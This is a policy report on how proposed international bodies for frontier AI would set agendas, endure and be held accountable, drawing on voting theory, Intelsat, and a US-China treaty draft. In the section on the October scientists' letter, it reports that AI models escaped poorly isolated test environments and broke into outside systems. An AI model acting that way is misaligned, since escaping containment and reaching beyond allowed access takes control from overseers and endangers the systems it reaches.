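# Agenda control, durability and accountability in proposed international bodies for frontier AI

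## What has been proposed, and the questions of agenda, durability and accountability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, but people in nearly every country use them, and an accident or crime involving one can cause harm far from where it was developed. Since about 2023, governments, researchers and some of the companies have proposed international bodies to study frontier AI, test it, write rules for it or build it jointly. As of early December 2026, no international body appears to hold binding authority over it. Evidence about how such a body would behave therefore has to come from written designs, existing advisory and voluntary AI bodies, and older organisations in other fields, such as CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), ITER (an international fusion project), the World Health Organization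 (WHO) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

### Four kinds of body

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out a typology that still fits most of the proposals. Some of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models any such body would want to examine. They started with eight functions. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier systems, and widening access to them. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves. They then grouped the functions into four institutional models, and left open whether states should create new organisations or use existing ones.

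A scientific panel, which Ho and colleagues call a Commission on Frontier AI, would establish what scientists know about the opportunities and risks but would not write rules. Their main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Ho and colleagues expected the panel to struggle with politicisation and with limited research on risks that have yet to appear. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, adds two objections from other scholars. Roberts points out that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and others argue that climate scientists have rich data, whereas restricted access to data often hampers researchers who study digital technologies.

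Ho and colleagues describe a standard-setting and verification agency, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, that would go further. It would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They compare it with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. An agency that monitors compliance needs far more from its members than one that only publishes standards. Ho and colleagues expect that it would be difficult to keep standards up to date with fast-moving systems and to give states a reason to join.

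The proposed AI Safety Project would be a joint research laboratory, with CERN and ITER as precedents. It would bring researchers and engineers together to work on safety and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Developers might refuse to hand over their models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work has the most direct effect. Some later proposals for a "CERN for AI" would have the laboratory build frontier models as well.

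Ho and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or obtain advanced systems and spread their use in underserved societies, somewhat as Gavi does with vaccines. One obstacle is that a general-purpose system useful to a health ministry may also be useful to someone planning an attack. Another is that many of the intended users lack the infrastructure and training to benefit.

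The four models are idealised, and real proposals mix them. *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals into seven models. It separates political norm-setting, policy coordination and enforcement, and adds a category that Ho and colleagues do not have, stabilisation and emergency response. It also notes that creating a new body is one of several approaches, alongside passing national laws with effects abroad, applying existing international law, and adapting existing organisations. States have lately leaned towards extending and adapting what already exists, and the review cautions that analogies with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed.

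### The parts of an organisation, and what it rests on

A formal international organisation usually has five parts, and the OPCW has all of them. Its founding instrument, the text that creates a body and sets its powers, is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every member has a seat in its assembly, the Conference of the States Parties, which adopts the programme and budget. A smaller council of 41 members, the Executive Council, supervises the work between sessions. The permanent staff, or secretariat, works under a Director-General and includes the inspectors. An expert organ, the Scientific Advisory Board, gives technical advice and has no vote.

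A seat in the assembly gives a member only limited influence over the budget. The secretariat drafts the programme, the council considers it and passes it on, and the assembly votes. By the time all members see the text, others have already decided much of what is in it.

Not every body has this structure. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations with a founding document from small treaty secretariats, which mainly help states carry out an agreement, and from informal groups of states such as the G7 and G20. Much of the difference comes from the legal form of the founding document.

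A treaty binds the states that ratify it and can oblige them to pay dues, admit inspectors and give notice before they leave. Ratification often requires a vote in a national parliament, so treaties are slow to make and amend.

A resolution of the United Nations General Assembly needs only a vote. It can create a body within the UN and give it tasks, staff and a share of the UN's budget, but it is generally only a recommendation to member states, and it cannot compel a company to give access to a laboratory. In August 2025 the General Assembly used a resolution to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, cites Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, as saying that states will not be able to review and perhaps strengthen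 them until 2027 or 2028. Members may nevertheless propose a new resolution at any time, and could use it to weaken what an earlier one set up.

A memorandum of understanding is less formal still. Ministers or agencies sign it, usually to record what they intend to do and without taking on legal obligations. Statements of intent are similar. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, of November 2026, the two countries' ministers undertake to "explore collaboration" in several areas, including exchanging testing practices between their national AI bodies. Officials can agree such a text within weeks, and a successor government can let it lapse as quickly. *International AI Institutions* notes a trend in US policy away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements. If the trend continues, the founders of an international body may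 have to accept a weaker founding instrument to include the United States.

### Three questions, and an invented example

Suppose twenty states set up an agency to test frontier models, with a budget of $100 million a year. One member pays $45 million of this and is home to most of the developers. In the third year, that member elects a government that campaigned against the agency.

Agenda control is the power to decide what the agency works on. The new government can influence the agenda without leaving the agency. It can use its seat on the council to keep an unwelcome study out of the work programme, or fund only the projects it likes. Because the agency goes on publishing reports, an outsider may not notice which ones are missing.

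Durability is the capacity to keep members, money and working functions over time. If the agency rests on a memorandum, the new government can stop paying. If salaries and computing contracts already commit the agency to spending $70 million a year and the remaining members contribute $55 million, it will be $15 million short before it has tested anything. A treaty with fixed dues and a year's notice of withdrawal would legally oblige the government to pay for that year, though it might still pay late or not at all. Even if the government pays, any developers who gave the agency their models because their own government wanted them to may stop when it no longer does.

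But the hostile government may have good reason to withhold money, for example if the agency has missed its targets or leaked a company's secrets. Accountability is the members' ability to set standards for a body, learn whether it meets them and impose consequences if it does not, and withholding money is one such consequence. A founding instrument that made this impossible would protect the agency from deserved correction as well as from sabotage.

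Something milder than the invented case has already happened to a national body. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on US companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The institute's legal existence was never in doubt, but a foreign government cut off part of what it needed for its work and then restored it.

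### The September 2026 call and the division at the UN

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the most prominent request so far for a new institution. It carries 22 names, from twenty countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the launch, according to *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

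The signatories called for companies to submit models to mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They called for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

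This would be a governance organisation in Ho and colleagues' terms, with some features of the emergency body that the later review added. The wording is cautious, because exploring an institution does not commit anyone to creating one, and an institution that enables verification might only approve methods for national testers to use. The largest gap is in the threshold clause. The signatories do not name who would define a threshold or who would certify that a system has crossed it, yet whoever does so would decide when the institution meets and what it discusses. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

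UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day and used nearly the same words to endorse exploring an institution. He also invited outside experts, including those at frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to contribute to the UN's scientific panel, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. His support has some influence at the UN, but only the member states can create the institution.

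Two days later France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the United States and China as answering "from opposite positions". In July 2025 China had already proposed its own intergovernmental organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. Although China opposed the American view, it had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian text at its launch. Despite their disagreement, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in the same period, according to the Center.

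These positions limit what a majority at the UN can achieve. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them control the brakes on AI. The General Assembly could vote to create an institution over American objections. The institution would have standards and perhaps a secretariat, but no assured access to most of the models it was meant to verify.

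### The scientists' letter and the Paris Call

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower proposal, on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The letter followed several cases in which models escaped poorly isolated test environments and broke into outside systems. The scientists want an international body to set standards for containment, meaning limits on what a system can reach and do, and to keep a registry of significant incidents that would eventually become public. Until better methods exist, they want developers to keep such models off external networks.

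According to Arab48 (2026), in *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة*, reporting containment failures to the new body would be mandatory. This would affect agenda control because incidents would come before the body without any member having to propose them. But somebody must have the power to require the reports, and the letter proposing the body gives it no legal authority over laboratories. The signatories want governments and technical experts to help design it.

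Experts disagree about how much the incidents prove. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This barely weakens the case for a registry, because investigators learn from engineering failures too. Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, compared the body's role to the study of aviation accidents, and added that shared reporting need not require every country to adopt the same regulations. The case for a new regulator is more open to dispute. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the bloc's own AI Act is sufficient for the risks from rogue systems.

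The most recent sizeable joint text is the Paris Call of 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the leaders of Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway and Finland among the participants, along with the US Treasury secretary and executives of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. So France, Britain and Japan, which were not on the September list, took part this time.

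The participants agreed on less in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September call as part of the groundwork and commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color reports that the framework will draw on an existing network of national AI institutes, and that the signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository and study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. The French presidency presented the text as the first of its kind to include commitments from companies. Its communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so members have little basis so far for holding one another accountable.

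The main AI bodies and designs, existing and proposed, are these:

| Name | Type | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Scientific panel | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Exists |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Forum of governments | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Exists |
| AI summits, since 2023 | Forum of governments and companies | No treaty; declarations and voluntary commitments | Exist as a series of meetings |
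| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Network of national AI institutes | No treaty | Exists |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Intergovernmental organisation | Agreement among member states | Proposed by China in July 2025 |
| US-China treaty draft | Rules and verification | Treaty, if states adopt it | Written design |
| Intelsat-style project | Joint development of frontier AI | Agreement among governments, if they adopt it | Written design |
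| CERN for AI | Joint research laboratory | Differs between proposals | Proposals only |
| Institution in the September 2026 call | Standards, verification and convening | None yet | Does not exist |
| Body in the scientists' letter | Containment standards and incident registry | None yet | Does not exist |

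## How the power to propose and to block shapes decisions

Members of a council or commission almost always have equal votes, but Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu point out that their procedural rights are usually unequal. One member chairs the meeting, one drafts the text, and one may be able to keep a subject off the agenda. Political scientists and economists have analysed these rights for decades, mostly in the context of American towns and legislatures. They model what follows from a given set of rules and preferences, so their results are not evidence of how any AI body has behaved.

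Proposal power is the right to put a text or work programme to a vote. An amendment right lets a member change that text before the final vote. Under a "closed rule", nobody can amend the proposal, so members must accept or reject it as written. Gatekeeping is the power to stop a body from considering a matter. A veto lets one member or organ block a decision that others support.

Having many votes is different from having the power to propose or to block. Under majority rule, a member with 60 percent of the votes wins every vote that takes place, but it gets nothing if a gatekeeper prevents the vote. A member with one vote among many can still get most of what it wants if it alone writes the proposals.

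### One agency, three members

Suppose three governments, A, B and C, run an agency that tests frontier models and must decide how strict the tests should be on a scale from 0 to 10. A wants 3, B wants 5 and C wants 9. Each prefers outcomes nearer its own number and accepts a proposal when it is indifferent. The present level is 2, and it stays there if they agree on nothing.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed a similar position in American local government, where a school board or public agency proposes a budget and residents can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back budget that the proposer does not control takes effect. The proposer, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, therefore looks for the proposal it likes best among those that enough voters find no worse than the fall-back.

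Suppose C sets the agenda under majority rule, and no amendments are allowed. The status quo of 2 is one point from A's ideal, so A will accept nothing above 4. It is three points from B's ideal of 5, so B will accept anything up to 8, which is equally far on the other side. C needs only one of their votes, so it proposes 8 and wins with B's support, although B gains nothing.

If A made the proposal instead, it would propose 3 and win. If B made it, B would propose 5 and win. The three votes are equal in every case, but the result ranges from 3 to 8 depending on who writes the proposal.

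C loses much of its advantage if members may amend freely. B moves to replace 8 with 5, and A supports the change. Nothing can then beat 5, because A and B would reject anything higher and B and C would reject anything lower. Members may still give up the right to amend. In the model in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks, 1999), a majority decides whether to allow amendments after it has seen a committee's proposal, and it almost always forbids them when more than one issue is at stake.

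Unanimity gives every member a veto. C must now satisfy A as well as B, so the most it can obtain is 4.

### Gatekeeping and decisions that leave no trace

Now suppose A decides whether the council discusses strictness at all, and members can amend freely if it does. A can foresee that the discussion would end at 5, two points from its ideal of 3, while the present level of 2 is only one point away. A therefore keeps the subject off the agenda, and the level stays at 2. A cannot get 3 without starting a discussion it does not control.

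Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, identified the same weakness in US congressional committees. A committee that can only hold back a bill has almost no influence after releasing it. They argue that committees remain powerful because they can influence a bill again at the end, when the House and Senate reconcile their versions. A petition with 218 signatures can force a bill out of a House committee, but bills released this way almost never became law.

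A final veto would also be better for the members than a gate. If A could reject the amended text, B and C would stop at 4, knowing that A would refuse anything higher. A would be no worse off than at 2, and the other two would be better off. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, reached the general result that giving an actor a gatekeeping right is inferior to giving the same actor an ordinary veto. They also surveyed governmental institutions and found that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent. So a treaty will probably contain no written gatekeeping right, even if a chair controls the timetable or custom requires consensus before an item goes on the agenda.

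*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argues that researchers who study only the decisions a community takes overlook the power to keep issues from being decided at all. People exercise this power by sustaining values and procedures that keep some issues out of public view, and when they are most successful, it can't be seen in any particular decision. In his study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl thought a local commission had little power because it neither initiated nor vetoed proposals. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the mayor might have avoided proposing anything the commission would oppose.

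The agency under unanimity is an example of this. C proposes 4, all three members vote yes, and the minutes record no veto. But if A could not veto, C would propose 8.

C's record can also mislead an observer, since every proposal it makes passes. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) warns against reading such a record as power, because a proposer may succeed every time by asking only for what others will accept. It defines "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the concept mixes deliberate, covert control with a general bias that nobody in particular is responsible for. The two need different remedies. A rule that any two members may add an agenda item would help if a chair were keeping an unwelcome study off the agenda, but not if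 no delegation thought of asking for the study, perhaps because they all get their technical advice from the same companies.

### When the default gets worse

Romer and Rosenthal's central result is that the worse the fall-back is for voters, the more the agenda setter can obtain, because voters lose more by rejecting the proposal. They suggested a test in Oregon, where a school board could spend up to a statutory amount without asking the voters. That amount was roughly a base from 1916 increased by 6 percent a year. Districts with a small base had a low fall-back, in many cases zero, so the model predicts that, other things equal, they would spend more than districts with a large base. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test when they published.

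If *q* is the default level for the testing agency, a member whose ideal *x* is above *q* will accept any level up to 2*x* − *q*. A's limit is therefore 6 − *q* and B's is 10 − *q*, so lowering the default by one point raises both limits by one point.

Suppose that nobody changes the written rules, but models outgrow the old tests until even dangerous systems pass them. The written level is still 2 and the effective level is 0. The results change as follows:

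| Rule | Default of 2 | Default of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| C proposes, majority, no amendments | 8 | 9 |
| Majority, free amendment | 5 | 5 |
| C proposes, unanimity, no amendments | 4 | 6 |
| A is gatekeeper, then free amendment | 2 (no change) | 5 |

A has the same veto as before, but using it now leaves A three points from its ideal, so A will accept 6. A also opens the gate, because 5 is only two points from its ideal. Under majority rule, C gets its ideal of 9.

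In the 1970s, supporters of zero-base review in the US proposed reviewing government programmes from a base of zero every five years to eliminate wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that, under such reviews, an agency could use the threat of closure to obtain a larger budget if most legislators would hate to see its programme close. A sunset clause in an international body's mandate could similarly strengthen whoever drafts the terms of renewal.

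A worsening default weakens a member's veto only if it leaves that member worse off. If A's ideal were 0, the default's fall from 2 to 0 would give A exactly what it wanted, and A would refuse every increase. A government that dislikes strict testing may be content to let the tests go out of date.

The member must also believe that the default has worsened. If A thinks the old tests still work, it acts as though the default were 2, keeps the gate closed and rejects anything above 4. If C misjudges A's belief under unanimity and proposes 6, A will vote no. If C is right that the old tests no longer work, all three are left at 0, which each likes less than 4.

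Members also have reason to misstate their beliefs. If A admitted that the tests have failed, the most it could be pressed to accept would rise from 4 to 6, while C gains if the others think the tests are useless. Someone with the authority to judge whether the tests still work can therefore affect the bargain without a vote, and so could whoever certified the capability thresholds in the September 2026 call.

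### Several issues and the order of votes

On a single scale, free amendment leads to 5 because a majority prefers 5 to every alternative. When members must settle several issues together, there is often no such winner, and the order of votes can decide the result. Someone who sets the order can then reach any outcome if voters consider only the choice immediately in front of them, as McKelvey observed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976, recounted in Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*). McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved under fairly weak assumptions that a chain of majority votes connects almost any two outcomes. The chain can end at an outcome that every voter likes less than some other available one.

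An example from Ali and colleagues shows how this happens, with the agency's members in place of their three voters. The choice is now between the present rules and three packages, each combining a level of strictness with rules on publishing results and sharing costs. The members rank them like this:

| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present rules | Package 3 | Package 2 | Package 1 |
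| B | Package 2 | Package 1 | Present rules | Package 3 |
| C | Package 1 | Present rules | Package 3 | Package 2 |

An agency has three voting members, A, B and C, and a chair without a vote. The chair prefers Package 3, then 2, then 1, and likes the present rules least. The chair first puts Package 1 against the present rules, and B and C vote for the package. Package 2 then beats Package 1 with the votes of A and B, and Package 3 beats Package 2 with the votes of A and C. The agency has now adopted a package that all three members rank below the original rules.

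If the chair must announce the whole sequence in advance, members who look ahead can limit the damage, and the chair can get no better than Package 2. But Ali and colleagues found that a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and has at least three rounds, gets Package 3 even from members who look ahead. With three rounds, A and C know that rejecting Package 1 in the first would not preserve the present rules, because the chair would propose it again in the second and then Package 2 in the third. Both prefer Package 3 to Package 2, so they vote yes at every stage, even though this means A starts by voting for Package 1, which it likes least. All three members would be better off if they rejected everything, but B and C would break such a pact in the last round to get Package 1.

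The chair's power depends on there being a deadline, as with a budget that must pass by 31 December. Ali and colleagues cite other work in which being able to reopen a decision without limit severely constrains the agenda setter. The chair's power also depends on the number of issues. In the standard model the chair is almost certain to prevail with three or more issues but usually not with one or two, so a chair can gain by bundling separate questions into one package. Feld, Grofman and Miller are more doubtful about how much power agenda control gives in practice. They show that a chair can move a group towards the centre of its members' preferences much more easily than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to produce outcomes near the centre.

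### Payments, exits, uncertainty and drafts

Romer and Rosenthal deliberately kept their model simple. It has a single vote, voters who do not trade favours, and a setter who knows exactly what the voters want. Relaxing these assumptions changes the results for the agency, sometimes by a lot.

A member can use side payments to overcome another's veto. With the original default of 2, C could get only 4 under unanimity. Suppose a point of strictness is worth $10 million to A and to B, and $20 million to C. C can pay A $40 million to accept 8 and still be $40 million better off than at 4, while B accepts 8 without payment. Unanimity then produces the same level as majority rule without amendments, but C has to pay for it. Donors can also influence an agenda less visibly, by choosing which projects to fund.

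Threats to leave have the opposite effect. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, those who lose the vote still live under the result, but a government can leave an agency. Suppose A is home to most of the developers and would be as well off outside the agency as it is at level 2. If C wins a majority for level 8, A leaves and the agency loses access to its companies' models. To keep A, the others must go no higher than 4. A member that the agency cannot do without therefore has something close to a veto under any voting rule.

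Uncertainty about what others will accept makes a proposer more cautious. If C thinks B's limit is equally likely to be 8 or 6, a proposal of 8 has an even chance of passing or of leaving the outcome at 2, which puts C four points from its ideal on average. A proposal of 6 is sure to pass and puts C three points away, so C proposes 6. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) examines uncertain turnout and repeated votes.

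The formal model also leaves out the influence of a secretariat that has no right to propose anything but writes the first draft. The closest parallel in this literature is the information advantage that Shepsle and Weingast list among the sources of committee power. They quote Thomas Reed, a nineteenth-century congressman, who called the typical House committee "the eye, the ear, the hand, and very often the brain" of the chamber. Suppose the agency's secretariat circulates a draft at level 7. Members may amend it, but writing a workable alternative would take six months and specialists most of them do not employ. The draft passes with the votes of B and C, although free amendment should have produced 5. Shepsle and Weingast note that lobbyists and a larger congressional staff have reduced the committees' advantage. In a testing agency, a member with its own capable AI institute could write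 a rival draft, but the other members would still have to rely on one of the two texts.

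## Voting rules in three designs: a US-China treaty, an Intelsat-style project and the Shanghai organisation

The leaders and scientists who called for new AI bodies in 2026 left the voting rules open. Two written designs go further: a draft treaty built around the United States and China, and a plan to develop advanced AI jointly, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Governments have already signed the founding agreement of a third body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but the official account of the signing contains no voting rules. In all three, it matters who proposes, who can block, what happens when members disagree, who appoints the head and who adopts the budget.

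### A treaty run by two governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop anyone from building one until it is safe to do so, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic used to train a model) and require approval for runs above 10²². They offer the text as an illustration and concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

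An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would carry it out. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. It also sets policy and adopts the budget, which only Council members fund, on a scale they agree. All "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, so any change fails without it.

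Either government could therefore block a new Director-General or a new budget. The article on the Council doesn't provide for a caretaker head or an extension of last year's budget, so a dispute could leave the technical body without a leader or money. Recalling a Director-General is presumably also a proactive decision. If so, Beijing could keep a Director-General whom Washington had come to distrust in office until the end of the term.

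The draft does not settle whether changes to the technical rules need the Council's approval before they take effect. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to definitions and safeguards, which suggests that they wait for approval. Under Article XIV, it "may change" them, subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that they take effect unless a member objects. The commentary supports the second reading, because it describes rapid decisions that "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". But Article III also allows the Director-General to immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This emergency power supports the first reading, because the Director-General would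 have little use for it if ordinary changes already took effect without approval.

Each government can stop a technical change on either reading. If changes need approval, a government can block one by not acting. If they stand unless vetoed, it has to object, and the other government will know that it did.

If researchers found a way to train a given model with a third of the computing power, a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that used to need 3 × 10²⁴. That gain is about a year's progress on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. The Director-General could cut the limit to a third at once, but either government could restore the old one 30 days later by withholding its approval. Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a strength because it protects the treaty against short-term pressure to relax it, but it also makes the treaty hard to tighten.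 The draft's restrictions on research into more efficient training are meant to prevent this problem. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on whether those restrictions work.

### What the other parties could do

Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join, but only Council members would vote. Other parties could suggest amendments, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. They could also attend a review conference every three years and take part in a debate if the Council invited them. Any of them could accuse another party of a violation, and the accused would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

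The other parties would have the most influence in the technical body's Research Controls division, where every party has a representative. This division decides which research is prohibited and which is only monitored. But the draft gives no voting rule for the representatives, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

Amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them. The Council must first circulate them to all parties with an explanation, but it does not need the parties' consent. A country's obligations could therefore change after it joins, and its only formal remedy would be to withdraw.

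The two governments would also have a veto over work in other countries. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP began, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve it in writing at the site. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much computation in about a week. If a Brazilian university planned such a run, either an American or a Chinese inspector could refuse it or demand changes, but Brazilian inspectors would have no such power over American or Chinese runs.

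### Deadlock and withdrawal

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site where a party may be breaking the rules. Any party may request one, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by letting both governments continue their own intelligence work. The technical body must also give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered.

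If the Council cannot agree about a suspected violation, a party may still act without its permission. Article XII allows "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, against anyone credibly suspected of trying to build superintelligence, whether or not they have joined the treaty. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions and diplomacy. The Council reviews them only afterwards. If a finding against a state counts as a proactive decision, the United States and China could each block a finding about its own attack.

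In the most serious disputes, failing to agree therefore leads to a much worse outcome than an unchanged rule. This could help the inspectors, since a government that turns them away risks losing a data centre. It could also help whichever government can better withstand a confrontation, because the other has more to lose if they fail to agree.

The treaty would have unlimited duration. A party could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues take this condition from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice. During the notice period, the departing state would have to give up or disable its monitored chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions.

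Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond those they could readily find in earlier treaties. To leave, the United States would have to remove or disable its largest data centres while China watched. A government that no longer accepted the treaty might refuse, and the others would then have to decide whether to use force. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as kill switches that would let each government shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

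### Intelsat's votes

The second design would build advanced AI instead of halting it. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill argue that if governments want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, Intelsat is a promising model because it gave allies some influence on terms the United States could accept. They do not argue that governments should do this. AGI here means AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

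The US Congress prepared for Intelsat in 1962 by creating COMSAT, a private company for which the US president appointed three of the 15 directors. The United States then negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the UN because it expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country there. The interim agreement came into force on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

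Under weighted voting, some members' votes count for more than others'. Intelsat's weights followed each member's expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the mainland and Hawaii increased the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1 percent. Later members could receive at most 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Forethought gives the resulting American minimum as 50.5 percent, but reducing 60.1 percent by 17 percent gives 49.9 percent. A minimum of 50.5 percent would require a starting share of about 61 percent.

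Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For some of these decisions, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States therefore could not pass a budget alone, and European governments could delay one for 60 days but could not block it if Canada, Australia and Japan all voted with the United States.

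Under the US-China draft, no budget passes if the governments disagree. Intelsat's rules made a budget easier to pass if members still disagreed after 60 days, and members knew this from the start. Most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous. That may reflect real agreement, or European members may have seen no point in opposing measures that would pass 60 days later anyway.

COMSAT also had advantages beyond its share of the vote. It managed the system, so the committee of members could not choose an independent head. It had ordered the first satellite before the governments signed.

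### How the interim deal ended

The 1964 terms were temporary and required the United States to convene talks on a definitive agreement that would let every party contribute to policy. American negotiators saw this promise as a concession they had to make to get early control, and they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. By October 1967, US officials were preparing a paper on the permanent arrangements. That paper, now in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, starts from Article IX of the interim agreement.

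Talks on new terms began in February 1969, and the terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent regardless of usage. COMSAT lost its management role after a transition that lasted until 1979. Members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. A new assembly gave each country one vote, while a board with seats based on investment shares handled daily management.

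Intelsat's near-monopoly depended partly on decisions its members had no vote on. In 1965 a White House memorandum barred the launch of rival communications satellites from the United States, and in 1984 President Reagan permitted competition. Fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to win over developing countries with satellite links, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought attributes the privatisation largely to developed countries withdrawing their support.

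### The same idea with AGI

MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and votes would follow equity, meaning each holder's ownership stake:

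| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not clearly specified |
| Later members, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

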